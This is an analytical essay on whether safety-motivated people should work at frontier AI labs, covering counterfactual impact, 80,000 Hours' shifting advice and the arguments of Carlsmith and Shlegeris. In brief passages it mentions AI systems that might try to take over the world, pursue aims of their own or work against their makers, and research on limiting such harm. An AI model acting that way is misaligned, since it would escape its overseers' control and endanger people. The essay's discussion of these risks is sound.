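# The counterfactual impact of safety-motivated people working at frontier AI labs

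## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees are safety-motivated, meaning they chose the job mainly to reduce the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Advisers have often urged people with this worry to work at the labs. Critics answer that the labs are the main source of the danger and that able recruits add to it. Many people on both sides come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most.

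Consider a software engineer who fears such a catastrophe and has an offer from a frontier lab to build tests that show whether a new model could help an amateur make a weapon. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened if she had declined. The lab wants the tests either way, so if she declines, it will probably hire somebody else to build them, perhaps a little worse or a few months later. She would do some other job, which might also reduce the risk. The total good her tests do is therefore not a measure of her impact. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if she accepts and *q* the probability if she declines. Taking the job reduces the risk by *q* − *p*, which is positive if her going to the lab makes the world safer. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so every estimate depends partly on an argument about what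 would have happened otherwise.

The size of the difference, and its sign, depend on five things:

- Who would do the job otherwise. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work had this person declined. A perfect stand-in would leave her with no effect on the lab's output, and a poor one with most of it.
- How far the work speeds AI up. Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which AI of a given power exists.
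- How far the work makes AI safer, whether through a research result, a better-guarded computer system or a changed decision about a release.
- What the job does to her. She may gain career capital, meaning skills, contacts, reputation and savings that raise what she can achieve later. She may also undergo value drift, a change in her aims or beliefs that comes from her surroundings and not from arguments she would endorse.
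- What else she could do. A government institute, a non-profit or a university may want the same skills, and the good she would have done there counts against the lab job.

The alternative to working at one frontier lab is sometimes working at another. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that when Anthropic wanted to hire him, his other offer was a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. He leaned towards OpenAI because he was still a little burned out from his start-up, a long relationship had just ended and the Anthropic job looked stressful. Then an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him, and Vendrov now regards that as the moment he decided to join. Had he refused, he would have gone to OpenAI for at least two months, so the usual comparison between a lab and an independent organisation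 hardly fits his case.

### Safety roles, capabilities roles and the jobs between them

A safety role is a lab job whose stated purpose is to reduce serious risk. The standard example is alignment research, which tries to get models to do what people intend. In August 2026, OpenAI's advertisement for a "Researcher, Alignment" had been open for two years, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial tracker of job postings. Other safety roles involve testing models for dangerous capabilities, guarding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run), and working on safety policy. Policy staff write and apply the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous the lab's models are. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023.

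A capabilities role is a lab job whose main effect is to make models more powerful or the company more successful. Jacob Coxon held such jobs for three years, doing pretraining research first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of recklessness.

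The definition also covers people who don't work on models. A salesperson, for example, brings in revenue that helps pay for the next training run. In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024), the careers charity 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly through work such as promoting products and courting investors.

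The charity thought that, among types of technical work, scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) contributed most to acceleration. It thought fine-tuning and building applications contributed less, although good products attract investment that pays for more fundamental progress. That ranking may be out of date, because labs have since relied more on training after pretraining to make models better at reasoning. An engineer who does such work today probably can't assume that it contributes little to acceleration.

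Many jobs fall between the two kinds, and the job title does not settle where.

In security, for example, an engineer who protects model weights from theft holds a safety role. OpenAI also advertises for application security engineers, whose work presumably protects its products and customers and so serves the business as well, though an intruder who gets in through a product might go on to do more serious harm. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, but that the benefit of communications work depends heavily on the company being responsible. A press officer who makes a lab look trustworthy does good only if the lab deserves the trust. In operations, someone who recruits for the whole company mostly helps it grow, whereas someone who helps the safety team coordinate with other departments may reduce risk without doing any research.

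Product work can be just as hard to classify. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A model's character affects both how it behaves in dangerous situations and whether customers like using it.

### Why the line blurs

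Part of the difficulty is that a "safety role" is defined by its purpose and a "capabilities role" by its main effect, so a single job can be both. If an alignment researcher succeeds in making a model follow instructions reliably, the model becomes both easier to control and more useful. More people then buy it, other developers build on it, and more money goes into the next model. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment work can speed up the field in this way, but guesses that a lot of it still reduces risk on balance. It offers no measurement to support that guess, and it acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which alignment research has helped.

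One person's career can also combine safety work with work on capabilities. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team called Model Policy and led work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. She also contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. An estimate of her counterfactual impact would have to count both the protection of users and whatever she added to the models themselves. A job can also turn out to be different from the one advertised. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for risk-reducing ones, and it warns employees to notice if their work changes and no longer has the effect they wanted.

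So the engineer cannot tell from her job title whether her impact is positive or negative. She has to ask how much risk her work removes and how much it adds. How much it adds depends on whether acceleration does harm at all, which is disputed.

### Whether acceleration is harmful

People who think work at a frontier lab is harmful point out that nobody has yet shown how to make AI much more capable than humans safe. Working that out takes time, as does writing laws and setting up bodies that can enforce them. If work at a lab brings such AI forward by a month, everyone working on those problems has a month less. 80,000 Hours considers this simple argument very powerful. The work may also speed up other labs, because rivals may hurry to keep up and because insights leak or get published. The charity also notes that labs compete for the same chips, talent and investment, so one lab's gain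 may come partly at the others' expense, which would offset some of the speedup. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because he thought AI was already progressing too fast and his team was working on chips to make it "much faster and cheaper". thezvi quotes his announcement in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

Others doubt that delaying powerful AI makes it safer. If AI researchers slow down for several years while chip factories do not, the researchers will have far more computing power when they speed up again, and they may pass quickly through stages that would otherwise have taken years. Safety researchers would then have little time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. If a careful lab slows down, a less careful one may also take the lead, and the world may end up with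 powerful AI at nearly the same date but in worse hands. Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify its rapid advances, including those in self-improving AI. It says it needs to get ahead of the "least cautious actors", a phrase that NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* quotes to attack it.

The overhang argument depends on hardware growing whether or not AI does. This is doubtful, because AI companies now pay for much of the hardware. Anthropic alone is committed to around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A slowdown that reduced demand for AI would presumably also reduce data centre construction, leaving fewer idle chips than the argument implies. OpenAI once defended rapid development on the similar grounds that gradual deployment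 gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours replied that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures undermined this defence in OpenAI's own case, although it did not refute the general point.

The argument about a less careful rival holds only if the leading company really is more careful and does something useful with its lead. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which labs compete over how carefully they build AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His secondhand report shows that specialists disagree, but not who is right. The prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing is more telling. On thezvi's reading, the company will not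 slow down on its own, and its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. A leader that will not slow down alone loses one of the main benefits its lead could bring, though it might still test and secure its models better than a rival would.

These disagreements change the estimated impact of a single job. Someone who mainly fears a shortage of time will count O'Callahan's chip design as harmful. Someone who expects an overhang would have to separate hardware work, which adds to the overhang, from work on algorithms, which might use it up sooner. Someone who trusts one lab more than the others may count even its sales jobs as good.

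### How many people the labs employ, and how many work on safety

The labs have grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the registration statement cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, Tetley (2026) reported from the Financial Times. It planned to hire in product development, engineering, research and sales, among other departments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Google DeepMind has about 4,000 employees. If OpenAI carries out its plan, the three labs together will employ roughly 17,000 people.

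The number of lab employees who work on safety is much less certain. Parmy Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, offers an estimate. The labs declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees.

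Glass.ai used a broad notion of safety work, which included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. The firm also looked among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that reward people for finding flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. The count therefore includes some people who work on problems such as users' mental health rather than on preventing a catastrophe, and perhaps some who are not employees. But public profiles often contain little detail about a researcher's work, and Olson concedes that the search probably missed relevant staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none supplied a better number. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number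 whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work runs through all its key teams. Even if the true total were three times what Glass.ai found, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce.

Glass.ai did not ask people why they took their jobs, so its figure of 373 does not measure how many employees are motivated by safety. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. People with safety concerns may well be training models or running product teams, and some people in safety roles may simply have wanted an interesting job.

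## How 80,000 Hours' advice on lab jobs has changed

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in an average career, helps people choose careers that do the most good. It publishes guides, podcasts and videos, gives free one-to-one advice and suggests candidates to employers. It also posts more than three thousand new jobs a year, according to *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* (80,000 Hours, 2026). It has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, so its advice on lab jobs matters to many safety-motivated people.

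80,000 Hours' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. She used to work at OpenAI and owns equity in both companies. 80,000 Hours discloses this in its guide to lab jobs, in a note attached to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles. In 2023 the note mentioned Karnofsky and the funder but not the marriage or the equity. 80,000 Hours also thanks Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, for his feedback on the guide.

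These ties are a reason to check the charity's comparisons between companies against other evidence. For example, the charity is more critical of OpenAI than of Anthropic, although Amodei owns shares in both companies, which makes her interest less one-sided than the marriage alone would suggest. The ties do not show that the funder or the labs influenced the advice, which became more critical of the labs while the ties were in place.

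### The 2022 survey

In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI-related catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. It chose the people it thought were best informed, and it knew they disagreed. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full, with minor edits and no names.

Four experts were broadly open to such jobs. Expert 8 thought AI safety would benefit from having people worried about AI risk throughout the field, and Expert 10 thought that one more engineer or researcher usually speeds progress only a little. Expert 1 recommended lab jobs to people early in their careers who would be a good fit, but not senior jobs in fundraising or publicity unless they really backed the lab. Expert 4 leaned towards a capabilities job for someone who wanted to learn if they kept friends who worried about AI risk and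 kept reading about it, and leaned against it otherwise.

Four others opposed capabilities work by default. Expert 3 advised people to avoid it and, if they had to do it, to keep the results private. Expert 5 approved only of jobs at companies that stay behind the frontier and publish nothing that helps others advance. Expert 9 urged talented people to work on alignment instead. Expert 7 allowed exceptions for research with a big benefit of some other kind.

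The remaining three experts' answers depended on the type of work or the person doing it. Expert 2 defended areas of safety research that are closely tied to capabilities. Expert 6 would avoid work on the main bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful safeguards. But Expert 6 also told students not to worry about their projects. Expert 11 approved of capabilities work at a large lab by people who could build trust between the labs and with the public, but thought anyone who couldn't tell whether they were doing that should stay out of capabilities research.

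This sorting is rough because almost every reply comes with conditions. If Experts 6 and 11 count as supporters, six of the eleven were in favour. A stricter reader might count Expert 4 as undecided.

The survey shows that well-informed people gave opposite advice, and why. Expert 1 and Expert 5, who were in opposing camps, both objected to work that generates excitement about AI capabilities. But the charity picked people with a range of views, so some disagreement was expected, and the numbers on each side are almost no evidence of opinion in the field. Half of the 22 people asked did not answer. The charity thought the replies were probably "a reasonable representation of the range of views" among all 22, but that does not show how common each view was. Anonymity may have made people more candid, but readers cannot tell which of the eleven worked at a lab or owned shares in one.

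The question was about jobs that advance capabilities, so someone who answered "no" did not necessarily oppose working at a lab. Expert 9, for example, was among the firmest opponents of capabilities work but thought that alignment teams at some widely criticised companies were probably doing good.

### The first review and Hilton's defence of it

80,000 Hours published its review of working at a "leading AI lab" in June 2023. It was already suggesting lab jobs in many of its other guides, including those on safety research and AI governance. It described the review as based on a medium-depth investigation, which consisted of the survey, a follow-up survey and a closer look at one or more key uncertainties. The review's overall recommendation was "it's complicated".

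The charity reused some of the survey replies almost word for word. Expert 6 had listed ways of making the training of large models more efficient, such as better architectures and better hardware, and nearly the same list appears in the review among the work to avoid. The charity also adopted Expert 10's advice to pay attention to what the company does, speak up when uncomfortable and stay able to leave. A few anonymous people therefore had a good deal of influence on what the charity told thousands of readers, although it presumably adopted only the points it agreed with.

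The review was fairly permissive about capabilities roles. The charity's best guess was that advancing AI capabilities in general is probably harmful, but it thought many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It told people early in their careers that career capital usually mattered more than the direct effect of their work, since they would probably have little effect, good or bad, at first. It guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

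80,000 Hours advised against some jobs unless the applicant felt "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. These included work on training very large models more efficiently. It guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising jobs were also somewhat likely to be harmful. 80,000 Hours didn't recommend one lab over another, writing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but that it was not really sure.

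Readers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, objected to this. One compared the question to asking whether to work at an oil company or on the first atomic bomb. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the review, replied that it was unclear whether progress in AI capabilities was good or bad overall, whereas he thought greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons were harmful. He added that a careful AI project might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he saw no equivalent for an oil company. This reply works only if at least one lab is careful, and the review left that for readers to judge.

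Another reader asked about a plan he often heard from engineers, which was to join a top lab, build their skills and push for safer decisions when it mattered. Hilton thought this was reasonable for many people and many roles, but he gave much more weight to the skills than to the influence, which he was sceptical about. The same reader worried that sending people to several competing labs could speed up the race between them. This is a serious problem for advice given to thousands of people, because a recommendation that makes sense for each reader could still strengthen every competitor at once.

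The same issue arose over the charity's job board. In May 2023 a critic complained to staff that the board was advertising jobs such as IT support at OpenAI and technical product management at Anthropic. The charity removed one of the jobs he had flagged, a software engineering post, but kept listing similar ones. He made his complaint public in February 2024. Hilton answered that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

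Hilton's defence, which followed from the review, was that a few years in a non-safety job can be worthwhile if a junior engineer adds little to capabilities, learns a lot, and later uses those skills to reduce risk. This depends on the engineer actually moving to safety work, and Hilton gave no evidence of how often that happens. The job board also didn't show applicants which jobs were listed for direct impact and which for career capital. After this exchange, the charity removed one more job, "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic, because it fell below the current bar for inclusion. Staff also found that links from the lab listings to the review had accidentally disappeared a few weeks earlier, and restored them.

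A copy of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* archived on 9 May 2024 mostly used "company" instead of "lab", but the advice was the same. It contained no specific warning about OpenAI, even though OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman the previous autumn and he had returned within days.

### The dispute over OpenAI on the job board

Later that month several senior safety staff left OpenAI, and the public learned that the company had used financial pressure to stop departing employees from criticising it. On 3 July Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the charity and similar services should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI because the company had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise safety. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but considered that case less clear.

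Raemon did not claim that nobody should work at OpenAI, but argued that doing good there would take unusual skill and a detailed understanding of the company, and that a public job board attracts people who have neither. Raemon did not demand that the charity withdraw its review, since a long article can set out the arguments on both sides, whereas a listing simply sends people to an employer.

Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. The charity had already tightened its listings after the news of the previous month. At OpenAI it now listed only information security jobs and direct safety work, a small percentage of the company's advertised jobs. Barnes said that the board existed to give people access to useful roles and did not endorse the organisations offering them. He argued that even a reckless company would want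 to keep its models from leaking, and that the world was better off if it succeeded.

Barnes's case for the security jobs was stronger than his case for the alignment jobs, because a security engineer can protect model weights whatever the company's motives are, while an alignment job is useful only if the company means the same thing by "alignment" as the applicant does. Barnes was relying largely on OpenAI's own descriptions of its teams. Raemon pointed out that the company had failed to give a safety team the computing power it had promised, and estimated a 60% chance that one advertised alignment job was really capabilities work with a safety label. Barnes answered that he did not expect the team descriptions to be plain lies. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. These conditions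 make the policy testable, but someone could spend a year in the wrong job before Barnes reconsidered the team.

Other commenters doubted that the charity could list a job without seeming to endorse the employer. Its reputation rests on helping people do good, and its job board had described the jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. One commenter argued that anybody able to do valuable safety work at OpenAI would already know of the company, so a listing would mainly persuade people who were hesitating. But a listing may also inform people, because an experienced security engineer could know OpenAI well without realising that security work there is relevant to catastrophic risk. Another commenter pointed out that a harmful organisation can still offer a very valuable job for the right person.

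There was little evidence about how readers understood the listings. The best available was a poll of EA Twitter users that another critic ran in 2023 or earlier, which drew 140 votes. About 55% of respondents had not known that the board included jobs meant to build career capital, with no way to tell which ones they were, and thought this important. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble the board's users, and they weren't asked whether a listing looks like an endorsement. Still, the result suggests that even people close to the charity could misunderstand what a listing meant.

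One commenter proposed splitting the job board in two, with one part for organisations 80,000 Hours was happy to support and another for any job that might do good. During the dispute, the charity made a smaller change by revising the disclaimers on its lab listings, and it kept OpenAI on the board.

### The August 2024 rewrite

The charity decided in May 2024 to revise its review because the events of the past year had made it more worried about work at frontier labs. The new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, appeared in August. The table compares it with the earlier text.

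| | June 2023 to May 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the employer | "Leading AI lab", later "leading AI company" | "Frontier AI company" |
| Stated research | Medium depth, with two surveys | In depth, with three surveys |
| Listed benefits | Many roles may reduce risk; career capital; a chance to shape the lab's governance, security and standards | Some roles may reduce risk; career capital; high pay and prestige |
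| Listed harms | Jobs are hard to get; risk of helping to build harmful AI; stress and frustration | Risk of helping to build or accelerate AI that could do extreme harm; incentives that make it harder to think objectively; stress |
| Non-safety roles | Many capabilities roles are acceptable, especially junior ones; avoid certain technical and commercial jobs unless the lab seems a force for good | Avoid the vast majority of jobs unless the company seems a force for good |
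| Specific warnings about OpenAI | None | The 2023 board crisis, the 2024 departures of safety staff and the agreements that silenced former employees |
| Recommendation | "It's complicated" | "It's complicated" |

The recommendation is worded the same in both versions, but the advice behind it has become stricter. 80,000 Hours previously asked readers to feel "awesome" about a lab before taking certain jobs there, mainly in efficient training, marketing, commercial work and fundraising. It now applies that condition to nearly every job outside safety, including product, design, human resources and operations. The later version would read as a warning to a junior product designer who might have found the 2023 version mildly encouraging.

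80,000 Hours also gives less weight now to the argument from career capital. It still thinks that lab jobs are among the best preparation for a career in AI safety, and that this can matter more than direct impact for someone just starting out. But it now lists disadvantages too, such as pay that makes it hard to leave and a financial stake that could worry later employers who value independence. In a note, it quotes Expert 8's argument from the survey that one more person adds very little to capabilities and may later do much for safety, but says it is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere, though it declines to say that the argument is never right.

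The charity also dropped influence over the lab from its list of benefits. In 2023 it counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security among the three main advantages. The later text describes influence on culture and decisions as a bonus that "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job. The charity also added a reply to the claim that someone else would do the work anyway, and expanded its list of places to work outside the labs.

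80,000 Hours remained positive about safety roles. It thinks they may be among the highest-impact jobs anywhere for people who are a good fit, and that this work can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall.

Most of the new evidence 80,000 Hours cited was about how companies, particularly OpenAI, had behaved. This helps applicants judge whether to trust an employer, but it does not measure how much one employee speeds up AI or reduces risk. The charity also based the rewrite on a third survey, but it links only to a write-up of the first, so readers cannot check how much expert opinion had changed. The stricter advice is therefore best understood as a response to declining trust in the labs, and it is weaker evidence about the effect of an individual job.

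### The 2025 change of strategy and the new book

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put most of its effort into helping AGI go well. It explained that frontier companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It planned to recruit more actively for AI jobs and to draw more attention to the important ones on its job board. Jobs in other fields would stay on the board but have to meet a higher standard.

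The announcement did not loosen 80,000 Hours' advice on labs. It gives working at an AI company as an example of a job where someone could do a lot of accidental harm and should keep asking whether their impact is positive. But the charity was now steering more of its audience towards AI careers, so any error in its guidance on labs would affect more people.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, published *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* in 2026. In an interview about the book on the charity's podcast, he described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. He argued that people should weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage, because a new graduate and a senior government official can have very different amounts of influence.

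The shorter the time to AGI, the harder it is to justify a harmful job by what it might lead to. This weakens the old case for taking a non-safety job to learn. If progress stalls, a graduate who spends three years in such a job at a lab before moving to safety work may have decades to use what she learned. If AGI arrives in 2029, she would have almost no time to use it, and any acceleration she caused would already have happened.

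The charity still values lab experience. In a 2026 guide to AI safety advocacy, which covers work such as lobbying and public campaigns, it says that having worked at a frontier company can make an advocate more credible.

The critic who ran the Twitter poll said in September 2023 that the problems with the job board were mostly resolved, after the charity promised clearer explanations and a way to identify the organisations it thought most promising. On 20 August 2026 he wrote that the board was misleading again. He did not say what had changed, so this is weak evidence that the board had got worse. The underlying difficulty probably remains, because staff told him in 2023 that they could not separate jobs listed for impact from jobs listed for career capital, as every job offers some of both.

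### The rule in September 2026

As of early September 2026, the online version of the review is still essentially the August 2024 text. 80,000 Hours has since added a warning about OpenAI's legal struggle to end direct control by its non-profit, updated some organisations' names and linked to newer material, including Joe Carlsmith's account of his move to Anthropic. The list of leading companies still dates from the summer of 2024, with Meta among the top four and xAI only a contender. 80,000 Hours warns that the article may become outdated quickly.

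80,000 Hours advises people who are a good fit for safety roles to consider them seriously. In its view, they do not have to believe that the company is good for the world, but it is much better to choose one that acknowledges catastrophic risks and has teams working on them. The charity also advises applicants to be prepared to leave if the work turns out to be harmful.

For other roles, the default is to stay away. The charity endorses a rule of thumb against work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It allows exceptions in the following cases:

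- The applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about them being a force for good. In that case even a sales or engineering job may be worthwhile.
- The job helps in a less direct way, as some operations jobs do. The charity guesses that such jobs are often beneficial, but it has written little about them.
- The work does speed up AI, but its risk-reducing effects probably outweigh this. The charity accepts that such cases exist and offers no formula for recognising them.
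- The job is somewhat harmful but would let the person do much more good later. Here the charity urges people to look hard for another route first, and to talk the choice over with others.

Under this rule, the engineer offered a job building tests for dangerous capabilities can accept it without deciding whether the lab is good for the world. If the same lab offered her a job training larger models, the answer would depend mostly on how much she trusted its leaders. Two equally careful applicants could follow the rule and reach opposite conclusions about that job.

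To help readers decide whom to trust, the charity tells them to look at costly actions, such as large investments and corporate deals, and to discount what managers and employees say, since people who believe in a company are more likely to work there. It also cites a ranking by AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety, which placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third when the charity wrote the guide. But the top-ranked company could still be too dangerous to help, and the charity does not say whether any lab is trustworthy enough for its readers to take an ordinary job there.

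## The case for taking the job

80,000 Hours leaves applicants to decide whether a lab deserves their help. Several people who work at labs or advise lab staff have published their own answers. The most modest is that a safety role is worth taking at a lab that is more careful than its rivals. A bolder answer is that the same role may do more good at a careless lab. The boldest is that safety-motivated people should also help make the models more powerful.

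### Safety work at a comparatively careful lab

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025, he explained why he was leaving to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, known as a model spec or constitution. He was not confident that this was the best way for him to help, but he thought it plausible enough to try.

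Carlsmith himself objects that an AI that tried to take over the world would most likely be disobeying its spec, so a better spec might not help. Writing an instruction not to take over the world is much easier than building a model that obeys it. He gives this objection some weight, but he thinks a model could also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its instructions say. The spec also affects other dangers, such as power-seeking people misusing AI, and he expects documents of this kind to matter in ways nobody has yet foreseen. These replies make it plausible that work on the spec matters, though not that it matters more than getting models to obey.

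Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, which is his answer to the more general objection that nobody should work there because it makes the world worse. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do them. It can study alignment in the most advanced models and publish the results, show officials and the public how models misbehave, set an example for other companies and support regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by contributing to the race between labs, faster AI development and the release of risky models. He thinks today's industry would be worse without Anthropic.

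He also points out problems with that comparison. If Anthropic did not exist, its staff would be doing other things, some of them perhaps more useful, and one possible harm of the company is that it draws so many safety-minded people into one place. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good when that would badly hurt its business. This caveat considerably shortens his list of benefits, because halting its own work when the danger became too great could destroy most of that business, whereas publishing alignment research usually does a company little harm. The remaining benefits are mostly research, information and the example the company sets, and these have to outweigh whatever it adds to the race.

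Someone who thinks Anthropic is harmful could still accept Carlsmith's decision to work there, because he asks whether his own work would do good and does not treat the company's overall effect as "a decisive crux". As a first guess, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so working for a harmful company does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith thinks this is true of several people he knows at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He has a similar intuition about safety researchers at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez.

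This does not settle the ethical question, because some people think it is wrong to work for a harmful organisation even when one's own work there does good, or that people should act as they would want everyone in a similar position to act. Carlsmith relies on a fairly strong intuition that the people he has in mind are doing the right thing, and does not try to refute these views in detail. His intuition will not persuade a critic who thinks they should resign.

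Carlsmith takes the job even though he puts the chance that advanced AI will wipe out humanity's future in the double digits and writes that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that outcome. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The most promising plan he knows, which he spent much of a year writing up, is to get lucky or to have less powerful AIs do the safety research in time. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he says, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

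But no such ban exists, and Carlsmith believes that some companies would go ahead whatever Anthropic did. The only justification he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He reasons similarly about his own job. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% if he stays away and 19.99% if he goes. Both figures are appalling, but only the difference between them depends on him. A high estimate of the danger is therefore not by itself a reason to refuse the job, although a mistake about whether he would lower or raise the risk matters more when the danger is high.

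People who want governments to restrain AI development may think Carlsmith should campaign for that instead. He supports such restraint, but argues that somebody also has to work out how to make advanced AI safe, because most proposed pauses are meant to allow time for that work. He adds that labs can make restraint more likely by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. One commenter found these answers weak and thought Carlsmith could achieve more as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he does not explain his thinking on this, so readers can't check one of the most important comparisons behind his choice.

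He intends to leave if he concludes that the job was a mistake, or if it stops him from writing for the public roughly as much as he wants, and to manage his finances so that he can afford to go. He thinks everyone who joins Anthropic should face the possibility that the company will help to cause human extinction. He also wants safety-minded people to compare Anthropic carefully with non-profits, governments and other labs before they add to its large share of the available talent. He accepts that drawback in his own case because the job suits him so well.

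Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic should be ready to support a global halt, and that a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone. He wishes he were more confident that it would. One commentator reads the company's 2026 prospectus to mean that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own. If that reading is right, the prospectus gives little reason for such confidence.

### A few people at a careless lab

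Carlsmith says he feels more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would joining some of its competitors, because he thinks its attitude to safety is better. If every safety-motivated applicant chose this way, the least careful labs might have no employees who worried about catastrophe.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris imagines ten safety-motivated employees at a lab in a great hurry. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops ways of limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were working against its makers. The lab he imagines pays lip service to AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that its models might pursue aims of their own. The ten do take it seriously, but they have a small computing budget and little political capital, so they have to make it "easier for the company to let them do their thing than to fire them". The company will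 drop any safety measure that gets in a colleague's way. But Shlegeris assumes that, as in many start-ups, employees can mostly work on what they think needs doing, so the ten can act fairly freely as long as their measures are inexpensive and require little of their colleagues.

He thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. They could collect evidence of danger that persuades others to care, put safety measures in place and do alignment research. Worried people outside the company would greatly outnumber them and could help by developing methods that work on a small budget.

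The ten employees' best strategy would depend on their company's position relative to other labs. If it were one of several at the frontier, they should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people at better labs. If it were well ahead, more careful labs behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could adopt, and the ten would presumably introduce it there.

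In the discussion under the post, Shlegeris says the argument does not apply to Anthropic, because many people there will already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. One more person adds much less to that effort, although Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. He usually advises people not to leave a lab that has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills. The first safety hire at a careless lab may therefore matter more than one more at Anthropic, even if the work is less pleasant.

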